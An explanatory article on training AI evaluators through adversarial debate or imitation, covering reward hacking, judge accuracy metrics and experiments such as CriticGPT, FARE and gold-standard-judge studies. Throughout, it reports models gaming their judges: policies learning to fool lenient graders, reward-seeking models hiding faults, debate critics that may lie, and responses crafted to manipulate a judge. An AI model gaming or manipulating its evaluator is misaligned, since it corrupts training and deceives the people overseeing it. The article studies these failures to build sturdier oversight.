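# Training AI evaluators by adversarial debate or by imitation of exemplary judgements

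## AI evaluators, error detection and two ways to train for it

An AI judge, also called an evaluator or grader, is a model that decides whether a piece of work is correct or good, or which of two pieces is better. The work usually comes from another AI model and may be a mathematical proof, a computer program or an answer to a medical question. Developers use judges because models now produce far more text than people can read, and ordinary software can check only part of it. They also use the judges' decisions to train other models. If a judge approves work that is wrong, this training teaches the other model to produce more of it.

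Researchers have two main ideas for training a judge to find errors. One is debate, in which AI models argue against each other in front of the judge and earn a reward for winning. The other is imitation, in which the judge learns to reproduce good example judgements.

### What an AI judge does

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a judge receives the original question, one or more responses, and instructions that set the kind of decision and the criteria for it. It produces a critique, which is a written account of what is wrong with the work, and a verdict, though a developer can ask for the verdict alone. The verdict may be a choice between two responses, a list of the faulty steps in a solution, a rating from 1 to 5, or a label of "correct" or "incorrect". When judging correctness, the judge sometimes has a reference answer to compare with. Without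 one, it has to find any error by itself, which is much harder.

Some judges only grade. They score models on benchmarks, or pick the best of several answers before a user sees any of them. Others supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries outputs and the training algorithm pushes it towards those that earn a higher reward. In competition mathematics a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Where no such check exists, developers take the reward from human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or from an AI judge (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, RLAIF). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the goal of training with an AI judge in the standard form:

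$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, x is a task, y is the model's response and r(x, y) is the judge's score. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself, π_ref. The expression does not include ground truth, the correct answer as known independently of any judge. If the judge gives a wrong response a high score, training pushes the model towards that response just as it would towards a right one.

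The score often combines several verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a rubric assigns a weight to each criterion and the judge marks each criterion true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a medical answer is judged on three criteria: it names the right drug (weight 5), gives the right dose (3) and mentions the main side effect (2). An answer whose only fault is the wrong dose should earn 0.7. If the judge overlooks the error, it awards 1.0, and the reward gives the model no incentive to correct the dose.

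In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to become more important in training. Nearly all tasks have some part that no program can score. For instance, a coding agent should write code that passes its tests and is also maintainable. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too many for a person to judge quickly. They also expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, so the judge will often be less able than the model it grades.

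### How judges and debaters learn

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to be more likely to reproduce given examples word by word. For a judge, the examples are verdicts, usually with the reasoning behind them, that the developer considers exemplary. Experts can write these judgements, but developers commonly take them from a stronger model, which is called distillation. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer starts with questions and responses for which the correct verdict is known, samples judgements from the stronger model, discards those with the wrong verdict and trains the judge on the rest. Reinforcement learning can also train a judge. It needs the correct verdicts but no example reasoning, because the judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict is right.

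Debate is a protocol in which two models argue against each other before a judge and each earns a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two instances of the same model defend opposite answers for three turns each, and the judge then picks one. In other versions, one model, the author, proposes a solution and another, the critic, attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the research paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set the rewards so that one side gains what the other loses. They sample the judge's verdict eight times, and if six of the eight favour the author, the author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

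In consultancy, the comparison case for debate, one model argues for its answer, which may be right or wrong, and has no opponent. Carro and colleagues let the judge question this model. They treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, where a model also has to satisfy an evaluator and nobody argues the other side.

The judge in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while the other models train against it. A frozen judge has fixed weaknesses, and a model that trains against it for many rounds can find them. The result is reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well with its judge without doing the task better. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a grading product that the company is now retiring, says that such a model can be recognised by its high scores from the grader and low scores from human experts. *Examining Reasoning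 LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern with a "gold-standard" AI judge in place of the experts. Researchers at OpenAI call a model reward-seeking if it pursues whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. Such a model behaves well as long as the two coincide, so the fault can stay hidden for a while.

### What it means for a judge to be good

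The usual measure of a judge is its agreement with an expert on a fixed test set. The tester collects responses once, obtains reference verdicts for them and counts how often the judge's verdicts match. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs this check before any judge supplies a reward. Its "expert" is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while Zhang and colleagues use the majority vote of three models stronger than the judge. Verdicts from models are cheap to collect, but a judge can earn a perfect score by sharing the reference's mistakes.

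Catching errors in unfamiliar work is a different ability. Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways work can be unfamiliar. The questions may be new, or the responses may come from newer and stronger models than those whose work the judge saw in training. Their judges were generally less accurate in both cases. A stronger model presumably makes fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining errors appear in otherwise competent work, so a judge that learned to spot obvious mistakes has fewer cues to rely on.

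Accuracy under pressure is whether the judge stays right while another model is trained to score well with it. Work from an unfamiliar author contains errors of all sorts, but work from a model in training contains more and more of the errors that this judge misses, because those are rewarded. Suppose a judge recognises 999 types of wrong solution and misses one. On a test set with equal numbers of each type, it catches 99.9% of the errors. If a model in training happens to produce the remaining type, it is rewarded and produces that type more often, and before long that type may make up most of what the judge sees. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calls reinforcement fine-tuning the "natural stress test" of a judge because the training loop can amplify even a small systematic bias. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*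 (2026) points to a related weakness in feedback that developers collect once and reuse. Its coverage stays the same while the model moves on to outputs unlike any in the collection.

A judge can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Zhang and colleagues found that higher-quality judgements did not always train better models, partly because of tied scores. The training algorithm learns from differences between the scores of several responses to the same question, so if a judge gives them all the same score, the model learns nothing, even if all the judge's verdicts are correct.

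### A worked example

A judge can assess most solutions correctly and still miss most errors. In an invented example, a model writes 100 solutions, 70 right and 30 wrong. The judge accepts 68 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | 68 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 70 |
| Solution is wrong | 20 (false positives, FP) | 10 (true negatives, TN) | 30 |
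| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is (68 + 10)/100 = 78%. The judge accepts 97% of the right solutions (its true positive rate) but rejects only 33% of the wrong ones (its true negative rate). A judge that accepted every solution without reading it would have an accuracy of 70%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table to measure how well verdicts track the truth:

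$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FN\times FP}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}}\times N_{\text{right}}\times N_{\text{wrong}}\times N_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

Each N is a row or column total from the table, giving the number of solutions that the judge accepts or rejects, or that are actually right or wrong.

For this judge, the numerator is 68 × 10 − 2 × 20 = 640. The denominator is the square root of 88 × 70 × 30 × 12, or about 1,489, so the MCC is about 0.43. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

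A stricter judge accepts 54 of the right solutions and 6 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 78%, but it catches 24 of the 30 errors and its MCC is about 0.53. When the verdict is used as a reward, the strict judge rewards right solutions 77% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, while the lenient judge rewards them 97% and 67% of the time. The model therefore gains much less from being right under the lenient judge.

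Suppose the model now trains against the lenient judge. It gets no better at mathematics but learns to present wrong solutions so convincingly that the judge accepts 27 of the 30. The average reward rises from 0.88 to 0.95, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the model had improved. But the judge's accuracy falls from 78% to 71%, and its MCC falls from 0.43 to 0.15.

Kenton and colleagues' working definition of reward hacking is a fall of this kind in the judge's MCC during training. They prefer MCC to accuracy because an imbalance between right and wrong solutions distorts it less, and because it also captures the opposite failure, in which a critic persuades the judge to reject good work. Calculating MCC requires known answers, but an AI judge is least needed for tasks that have them. Kenton and colleagues address this by using mathematics problems and keeping the answers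 out of the debate training, so the answers are used only to measure the results.

### The case for an opponent and the case for examples

The argument for adding an opponent is that training rewards the model that writes a solution, the solver, for a favourable verdict, so it has no incentive to point out a weak step and some incentive to disguise one. A judge that reads only the solution sees only the case in its favour, and if the solver is more capable, the judge may miss the flaw however carefully it reads. A critic that is rewarded when the solution fails has an incentive to look for flaws. If it is as capable as the solver, it can find flaws the judge would miss, and the judge then has the easier job of checking one disputed step. Kenton and colleagues have one model play both roles, so the critic improves along with the solver.

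Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the merits. The critic may even lie. They accept this because, after training, they keep only the author's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Their proposal rests on a broader hypothesis that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. If they are right, no collection of examples is good enough by itself, because a judge that has finished learning from examples is also a fixed source of reward.

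The argument for training on examples is that error detection is a skill, like marking exam papers or refereeing for a journal. A good examiner knows where a certain kind of proof tends to fail and which gaps are serious, without needing anyone to argue the point. Examiners learn this largely from work that others have marked. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of criticism, so a small number of examples may be enough to bring out the ability. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which concerns critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy, draws that conclusion because a judge improved after training on a few hundred expert ratings. Xu and colleagues instead emphasised quantity, assembling 2.5 million training samples across five kinds of evaluation to expose the judge to a wide range of tasks and authors before anyone relies on it.

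Supporters of examples can also use the comparison with a lawyer to argue against debate. A critic rewarded according to the judge's verdict has the same incentive as the author to exploit the judge's biases, a failure that Carro and colleagues call judge hacking. An opponent helps only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one, which is a large part of the skill the judge lacked. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives this side some theoretical support. It shows that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge, and that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in learning.

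Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides focus on different abilities. Supporters of training on exemplary judgements mainly cite a judge's agreement with experts on a fixed set of work, while supporters of debate are mainly concerned with its accuracy under adversarial pressure. A judge could agree closely with experts and still fail under that pressure, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* itself names reward hacking as a likely major challenge once other models are trained against such judges.

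### Where an opponent can enter

A developer can combine debate and imitation, because an opponent can enter at three separate points and the choice at one does not determine the choice at the others. For example, a judge trained purely by imitation can read debates, and a judge trained on adversarial material can later read solutions without a critic.

The simplest intervention is to give the judge a critique or the transcript of a debate to read along with the work before it gives its verdict. This doesn't require changing any model's parameters, and Carro and colleagues run all their debates without any training. If the verdicts improve, the transcript probably drew the judge's attention to something it would otherwise have missed or misjudged.

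An opponent can also shape how the debaters learn. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, train models to win debates with data from self-play, in which a model argues against itself. Kenton and colleagues train author and critic together against their frozen judge. This gives the author an incentive to avoid weak steps, because the critic will attack them. The hope is that the model keeps this habit when it later answers questions with no critic present.

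The judge itself can also be trained on arguments or faulty work from models that gain by misleading it. In on-policy judge training, these models respond to the current version of the judge, so the training material keeps targeting its weaknesses as they change. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) described a plan of this type, which was to make a judge better at judging debates between models and, in parallel, to train a debater to produce stronger arguments. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a method without debate, in which one model generates answers while a judge learns to tell them from a set of reference answers. The generator's only reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference. The reference answers set the standard, as in imitation, and the generator keeps supplying the judge with harder cases.

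## Training a judge to copy example judgements

Most of the effort in imitation goes into assembling the examples, because training uses the same next-token prediction that produced the language model.

### Building the examples

The developer first needs work whose correctness is known. One way to get it is to sample many solutions and compare their final answers with an answer key. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 20 responses per question from 12 different models so that their judges, called FARE, would see many styles of mistake. Another way is to damage correct work. For software function calls, Xu and colleagues used a program that added an unneeded argument or a value of the wrong type. De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, altered the numbers that went into clinical calculations and swapped the chosen option in exam questions. Damaging work by rule also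 lets the developer set how hard it is to judge. De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues ranked damaged versions by quality and paired them up, and their best judge picked the better version in 69% of the pairs closest in quality and 90% of those furthest apart.

The developer then obtains a judgement for each item, with or without a critique, and discards those with the wrong verdict. De Oliveira and colleagues gave each judgement one point for following the required format, one for containing a verdict that a program could read, and one for agreeing with the known answer. They kept only the judgements with all three points, about 48,000. *EQA-RM* (2025), which trains a judge for agents that answer questions about their physical surroundings, also discards judgements that were too easy to get right. These filters check the verdict but not the reasoning. With two possible verdicts, a guess is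 right half the time, so a critique that blames the wrong step can easily get through.

After training, the developer tests the judge on items it has not seen. A judge that chooses between two responses may favour whichever comes first. Singh and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge picked the better response both times. They report this as consistent accuracy, on which a judge that guesses scores 25%. De Oliveira and colleagues ran each comparison three times to see whether the verdict changed, and counted unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

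### The loss and a worked example

Training lowers the imitation loss, which for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\left(j_t \mid x,\,w,\,j_{<t}\right)$$

Here x is the task, w is the work, and j₁ to j_T are the tokens of the example judgement. The term π_θ is the probability that the judge, with parameters θ, gives to the next token of the example after reading the task, the work and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum covers only the judgement. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) follow this usual practice in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Including the task and the work would also train the judge to write flawed solutions.

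The loss measures how closely the judge's output matches the example, token by token, and not whether the judgement is true. A judge that describes the same error in different words has a higher loss than one that copies the example's wording but gives the wrong number for the faulty step.

An invented training item might look like this:

> Task: Find every real number x for which x² = 5x.
>
> Work: Step 1. Divide both sides by x, which gives x = 5. Step 2. Check: 5² = 25 and 5 × 5 = 25. The answer is x = 5.
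>
> Example judgement: Step 1 divides by x, which is valid only if x is not zero. But x = 0 also satisfies the equation, so the answer misses a solution. Verdict: incorrect

The solution includes a check that succeeds, so a careless judge would probably accept it. Suppose the developer trains on the verdict alone, and the judge at first gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. Training might raise the probability to 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.11. But the verdict doesn't indicate which step is wrong. The judge can lower its loss by using any feature that this solution shares with other wrong ones, whether that is the division by a variable or something accidental, such as the solution's short length or single answer. The accidental features should stop being useful over many varied examples, unless they are in fact correlated with errors.

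Verdict-only examples are easy to produce, and developers use them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes small judges trained on lists of yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o, one for each criterion in a rubric, with no reasoning attached.

The written critique adds information during training because it locates the error and explains why it is wrong. It also helps when the judge is in use, because a language model computes each token from everything before it. A judge that has just written that x = 0 satisfies the equation can reach its verdict much more easily.

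How much the critique helps depends on the judge and the task. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 69.2% without a critique and 66.0% with one on benchmarks that ask for the better of two responses. The 20-billion-parameter judge scored about the same either way on those benchmarks, but its score for finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution fell from 84.4 to 73.3 when it could write neither a critique nor preliminary reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that asking for a direct verdict generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models became much less stable, while some of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning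 was essential in the experiment with that judge.

### Human experts and inserted bugs

Early work relied on examples written by people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. In one example, a model's summary set a story in a medieval kingdom when the narrator was a character in the game Minecraft, and the labeller wrote that the summary should mention the video game. The researchers collected tens of thousands of critiques and trained models to imitate them. Other labellers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labellers without help.

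Human critiques are slow to produce, and their quality depends on the writer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that experienced contractors took around fifty minutes to review one piece of code and still missed many bugs. To train their critic, CriticGPT, they instead had contractors insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describe it as though they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

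CriticGPT learned from rankings of critiques rather than by copying these descriptions. The contractors ranked their own description alongside three model-written critiques, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to get high scores from the reward model. The reference description made the ranking more reliable because a rater who knows where the bug is can immediately see whether a critique mentions it. When McAleese and colleagues left the inserted bugs out of the training data, the critic was much worse at finding both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

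On natural errors in code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a human reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who worked without critiques marked down only 6% of such answers. CriticGPT's main fault was inventing bugs, which it did less often than ChatGPT but far more often than people.

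### Examples written by models

Later projects have mostly replaced the human writers with models, and the simplest source is a stronger model. De Oliveira and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to teach a model with 8 billion parameters. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to comment on every step of 10,000 mathematical solutions and kept 5,056 of the results after filtering. The disadvantage, as the FARE developers point out, is that a teacher's judgements are unlike anything the student would write. During training the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes. The choice of teacher also greatly affects the result.

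A judge can avoid this problem by training on its own correct judgements. Wang and colleagues started with about 20,000 user requests and no human verdicts. For each request, a model wrote an ordinary answer, then made up a similar but different request and answered that one. The second answer is well written but responds to the wrong question, so the first should be better. The judge compared each pair 15 times, and the researchers kept one judgement that reached the expected verdict, or dropped the pair if none did. They retrained the original model on these judgements, used the new judge to produce the next set, and repeated the process. For the first round, the judgements came from another model, Mixtral. On RewardBench, a test of judges, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and to 88.3% after five. The same starting model trained on human-labelled comparisons reached 85.6%.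 Agreement with human raters on another test, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

FARE applies the same principle on a larger scale. For each of 2.5 million items, Xu and colleagues sampled four judgements from the current version of the judge and trained it on one that was correct. They worked in batches, starting each with the items the judge found easiest. This ordering raised the smaller judge's score for finding faulty steps from 53.4 to 58.0.

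Self-training cannot directly teach a judge to catch the errors it always misses, which matter most for error detection. If the judge misses an error in every attempt, it has no correct judgement to learn from, and the item drops out of the training set. The judge becomes more reliable on errors it sometimes catches, but improves on those it always misses only if the skill carries over. A teacher or a human expert can supply critiques for these errors.

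### Errors inserted on purpose

A developer who inserts errors knows where they are, but the insertion may leave a trace that a judge learns to detect instead of the error. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the bugs were not obviously artificial, though larger models did better. The researchers still list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation.

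Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that this training can go badly wrong when the examples accidentally give away the answer. They studied logs from an agent that plays a text-based game. The makers of the data set had disturbed the agent at one step in each run, and the judge had to name that step. In nearly every log, the disturbance also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Two open models fine-tuned on the correct step numbers scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1 without such training scored 58.8%.

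Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error and left the error in place. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges lost at most 9. So the near-perfect scores had come largely from the side effect, and a test set built the same way as the training set could not have revealed this.

Natural errors seem to contain fewer such traces. On another benchmark, a simple classifier given only the words of one step at a time identified 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 identified 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error came largely from different subject areas, which explains part of the difference. A developer can reduce the problem by sampling natural mistakes, or by having an opponent model produce errors that the current judge often misses.

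### Examples and rubrics in the prompt

A judge can also imitate exemplary judgements without training if the developer puts a few of them in the prompt. This takes almost no setup and works with models whose parameters the developer cannot change.

A handful of examples seems to be enough. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used them to make models reproduce the preferences of individual human evaluators. Four examples worked significantly better than one, but eight worked no better than four. The kind of example had a more reliable effect than the number, and the choice of model had little effect. On a related task, diagnosing uncommon medical cases, *MedUPS* (2026) found that five examples showing only the correct answer lowered the accuracy of every open model and of both leading commercial variants, probably because the models copied the examples' brevity and reasoned less. If the same happens in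 judging, verdict-only examples in a prompt could do harm, and examples with full reasoning would be safer.

A rubric in the prompt gives the judge an expert's criteria but not the expert's judgements of particular cases, and its value depends heavily on who wrote it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a comparison on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judging accuracy by 27% on average. It also cites a case in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark JudgeBench from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), human rubrics written for the specific question work better than general ones. Models tend to write generic criteria, but they write better ones when first shown rubrics for similar questions.

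More detail does not always help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites measurements on essay scoring and instruction following in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to help, while greater complexity hurt. In its own experiment, clarifying the wording of rubrics without using any human verdicts made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier that saw only the text of the rubric, not the response, predicted the judge's output better than chance. Some of this predictability may be legitimate, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it means a judge's verdicts can look sensible even when they depend little on the response.

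### Which tokens get the credit

The imitation loss includes every token of the example, although only a few of them determine whether the judge finds the error. The judgement in the worked example has about 35 tokens. A half-trained judge that is inclined to comment on step 2 might give the token "1" in "Step 1" a probability of only 0.2, which would add 1.61 to the loss. The text before the verdict already mentions a missing solution, so the judge might give "incorrect" a probability of 0.98, which would add only 0.02. If the other 33 tokens add 0.5 each on average, the total is about 18.1. The token that locates the error then makes up 9% of the loss and the verdict 0.1%. Much of the rest comes from phrasing that could have been different without making the critique worse.

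Mixing in verdict-only examples partly solves this problem, because the loss on those examples comes entirely from the verdict. Xu and colleagues removed the critique from 40% of the judgements used to train their smaller judge and from 60% for the larger one. Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts has a similar problem, since it usually gives every token in a judgement the same credit.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, propose a more targeted method. Their data come from people who compared two responses and explained their preference in a sentence or two. One model plays two roles. As the student, it reads the task and the responses and writes its own judgement. As the teacher, it reads the same material plus the human explanation, and predicts what should come next at each point in the student's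 text. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big)\right]$$

Here s_t is everything the student has read and written up to position t, z is the human explanation, and the D_KL term measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The term is zero where the explanation doesn't change the predictions, so the student learns mostly from the words where it does. In the judgements that Hong and colleagues analysed, the passages that name and define the judging criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

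They then drop the 70% of positions with the highest entropy shift, which is the student's uncertainty about the next token minus the teacher's, and train on the rest. A large positive shift means the explanation has made the teacher more certain. In one case the human had written "correctly includes", and the teacher put 97% of its probability on the word "Correctness". A large negative shift means the explanation has made the teacher spread its probability over more words. In another case, a student judging a story had settled on "Originality", but the human cared about verifiable facts, and the teacher divided its probability among words such as "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues think the judge memorises an expression from the first kind of position and learns the idea behind it from the second.

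On two benchmarks for judges, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 82.5% when trained with this selection, 80.2% when trained on all positions and 80.3% after reinforcement learning on verdicts. Dropping 70% of positions at random gave 79.6%, and dropping those with the lowest shift gave 79.2%, so the gain depends on which positions remain. It is less certain whether memorisation is the reason, although the judge trained with the selection used a wider range of criteria.

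The improvement was greatest on tasks where the hard part is choosing what to look for. On chat responses, the method scored 80.5%, compared with 74.1% for reinforcement learning. In mathematics, it matched reinforcement learning on one benchmark and trailed on the other, 84.2% to 87.4%. The results are therefore better evidence that the method helps a judge use the right criteria than that it helps a judge find a faulty step. The method also needs human explanations that identify the deciding point, because a vague comment gives the teacher little useful information.

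### Does imitation teach judging or only its form?

A common objection is that a model trained on example judgements learns to write like a judge without learning to judge. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, states the general view as "Supervised fine-tuning teaches form." Some developers plan their training accordingly. *EQA-RM* describes its imitation stage as mainly teaching the output format and a baseline quality before reinforcement learning.

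*Stepwise Think-Critique*, the clearest case, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own steps. After imitating filtered critiques from GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. It had learned to produce well-formed critiques that nearly always ended in approval. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts on the final answer then raised the rejection rate for wrong answers to 42.6%, but lowered the acceptance rate for correct ones to 89.8%. Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges are a second case, having learned where the reasoning stopped but very little about errors.

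FARE is the best evidence that imitation can improve more than the format of a judge's answers. It was trained only by imitation. Its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, already scored 73.9 on a benchmark that asks for the faulty step in mathematical solutions, so it could clearly present a judgement. After training it scored 84.4, slightly above the much larger gpt-oss-120B and almost level with GPT-5 at 84.6. Better formatting is unlikely to explain so large a gain on a task that consists of locating errors. However, Xu and colleagues trained only on judgements whose verdicts were right, so the filter supplied the information about truth that the imitation loss lacks. Sampling judgements and keeping the correct ones is already close to rewarding correct judgements.

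Learning the form of the example judgements can also be a useful first step before reinforcement learning. De Oliveira and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the model's accuracy by 6 percentage points, while imitation followed by reinforcement learning produced the best judge, with 81% accuracy. They conclude that the model needed some grounding in the medical material before rewards could help, though they tested only one model.

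An older finding may explain why imitation works in some cases and fails in others. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad than at writing down what was wrong, and larger models showed no clear sign of closing the gap. This suggests that the models had relevant knowledge they did not express. Examples can bring out such knowledge, but a small model that cannot follow the mathematics has much less of it, so a few thousand examples from GPT-5 would teach it little beyond their style.

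## How well judges trained by imitation hold up

A judge trained by imitation usually does well on test items drawn from the same source as its examples. But in use, it may have to reward a model that learns to exploit it, grade work from newer models, or judge answers to unfamiliar questions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, provides the most detailed evidence on using such judges as a source of reward.

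### An experiment with a gold-standard judge

Liu and colleagues worked with general user requests, many of them open-ended, where no program can check the response. They chose a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and treated its scores as correct by definition. All the smaller judges therefore learned from the same source. The researchers could also use the gold-standard judge at any point to check whether a policy (a model in training) had really improved. However, these scores cannot reveal the gold-standard judge's own mistakes.

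The gold-standard judge reasoned at length about each of 164,000 responses from a range of models and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on its output in two ways. Score-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its score. The researchers then gave the reasoning judges a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold-standard ones. This mainly cut malformed judgements, such as endless repetition, from 5–10% of the total to under 1%, so most of these judges' ability came from imitation.

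Finally, the judges supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on requests the judges had not seen. Early trials had produced responses designed to manipulate the judge, so the judges were instructed to treat any such response as very poor.

### Agreement on the fixed test and results in training

The researchers measured agreement with the gold-standard judge by Krippendorff's alpha:

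$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

For numerical scores, D_observed is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same response, and D_expected is the average squared difference if the scores were paired at random. Identical scores give 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Liu and colleagues multiply the result by 100.

On 738 test responses, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9, so a developer choosing between them on this test would have picked the score-only judge.

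Policy training gave a very different result. Policies trained with score-only judges of every size earned higher and higher scores from those judges, and most reached the maximum of 9. But the gold-standard judge's scores for the same policies eventually fell sharply, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. A larger score-only judge allowed a higher peak in the gold-standard scores and delayed their fall, but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

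Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly the maximum score from their own judges, but their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, eventually got worse.

| Judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
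|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell sharply |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with high effort |
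| 8B, copied reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium effort |

### Why similar judges behaved so differently

The fixed test contains ordinary responses from the same source as the training examples, where a confident tone or tidy structure often accompanies quality. A score-only judge can therefore do well on the test by relying on these features, but a policy in training can learn to produce them without the quality. A reasoning judge has to work through the request and the response before it gives a score, which probably makes superficial features less effective. But some other judges in the table also wrote reasoning and still failed, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

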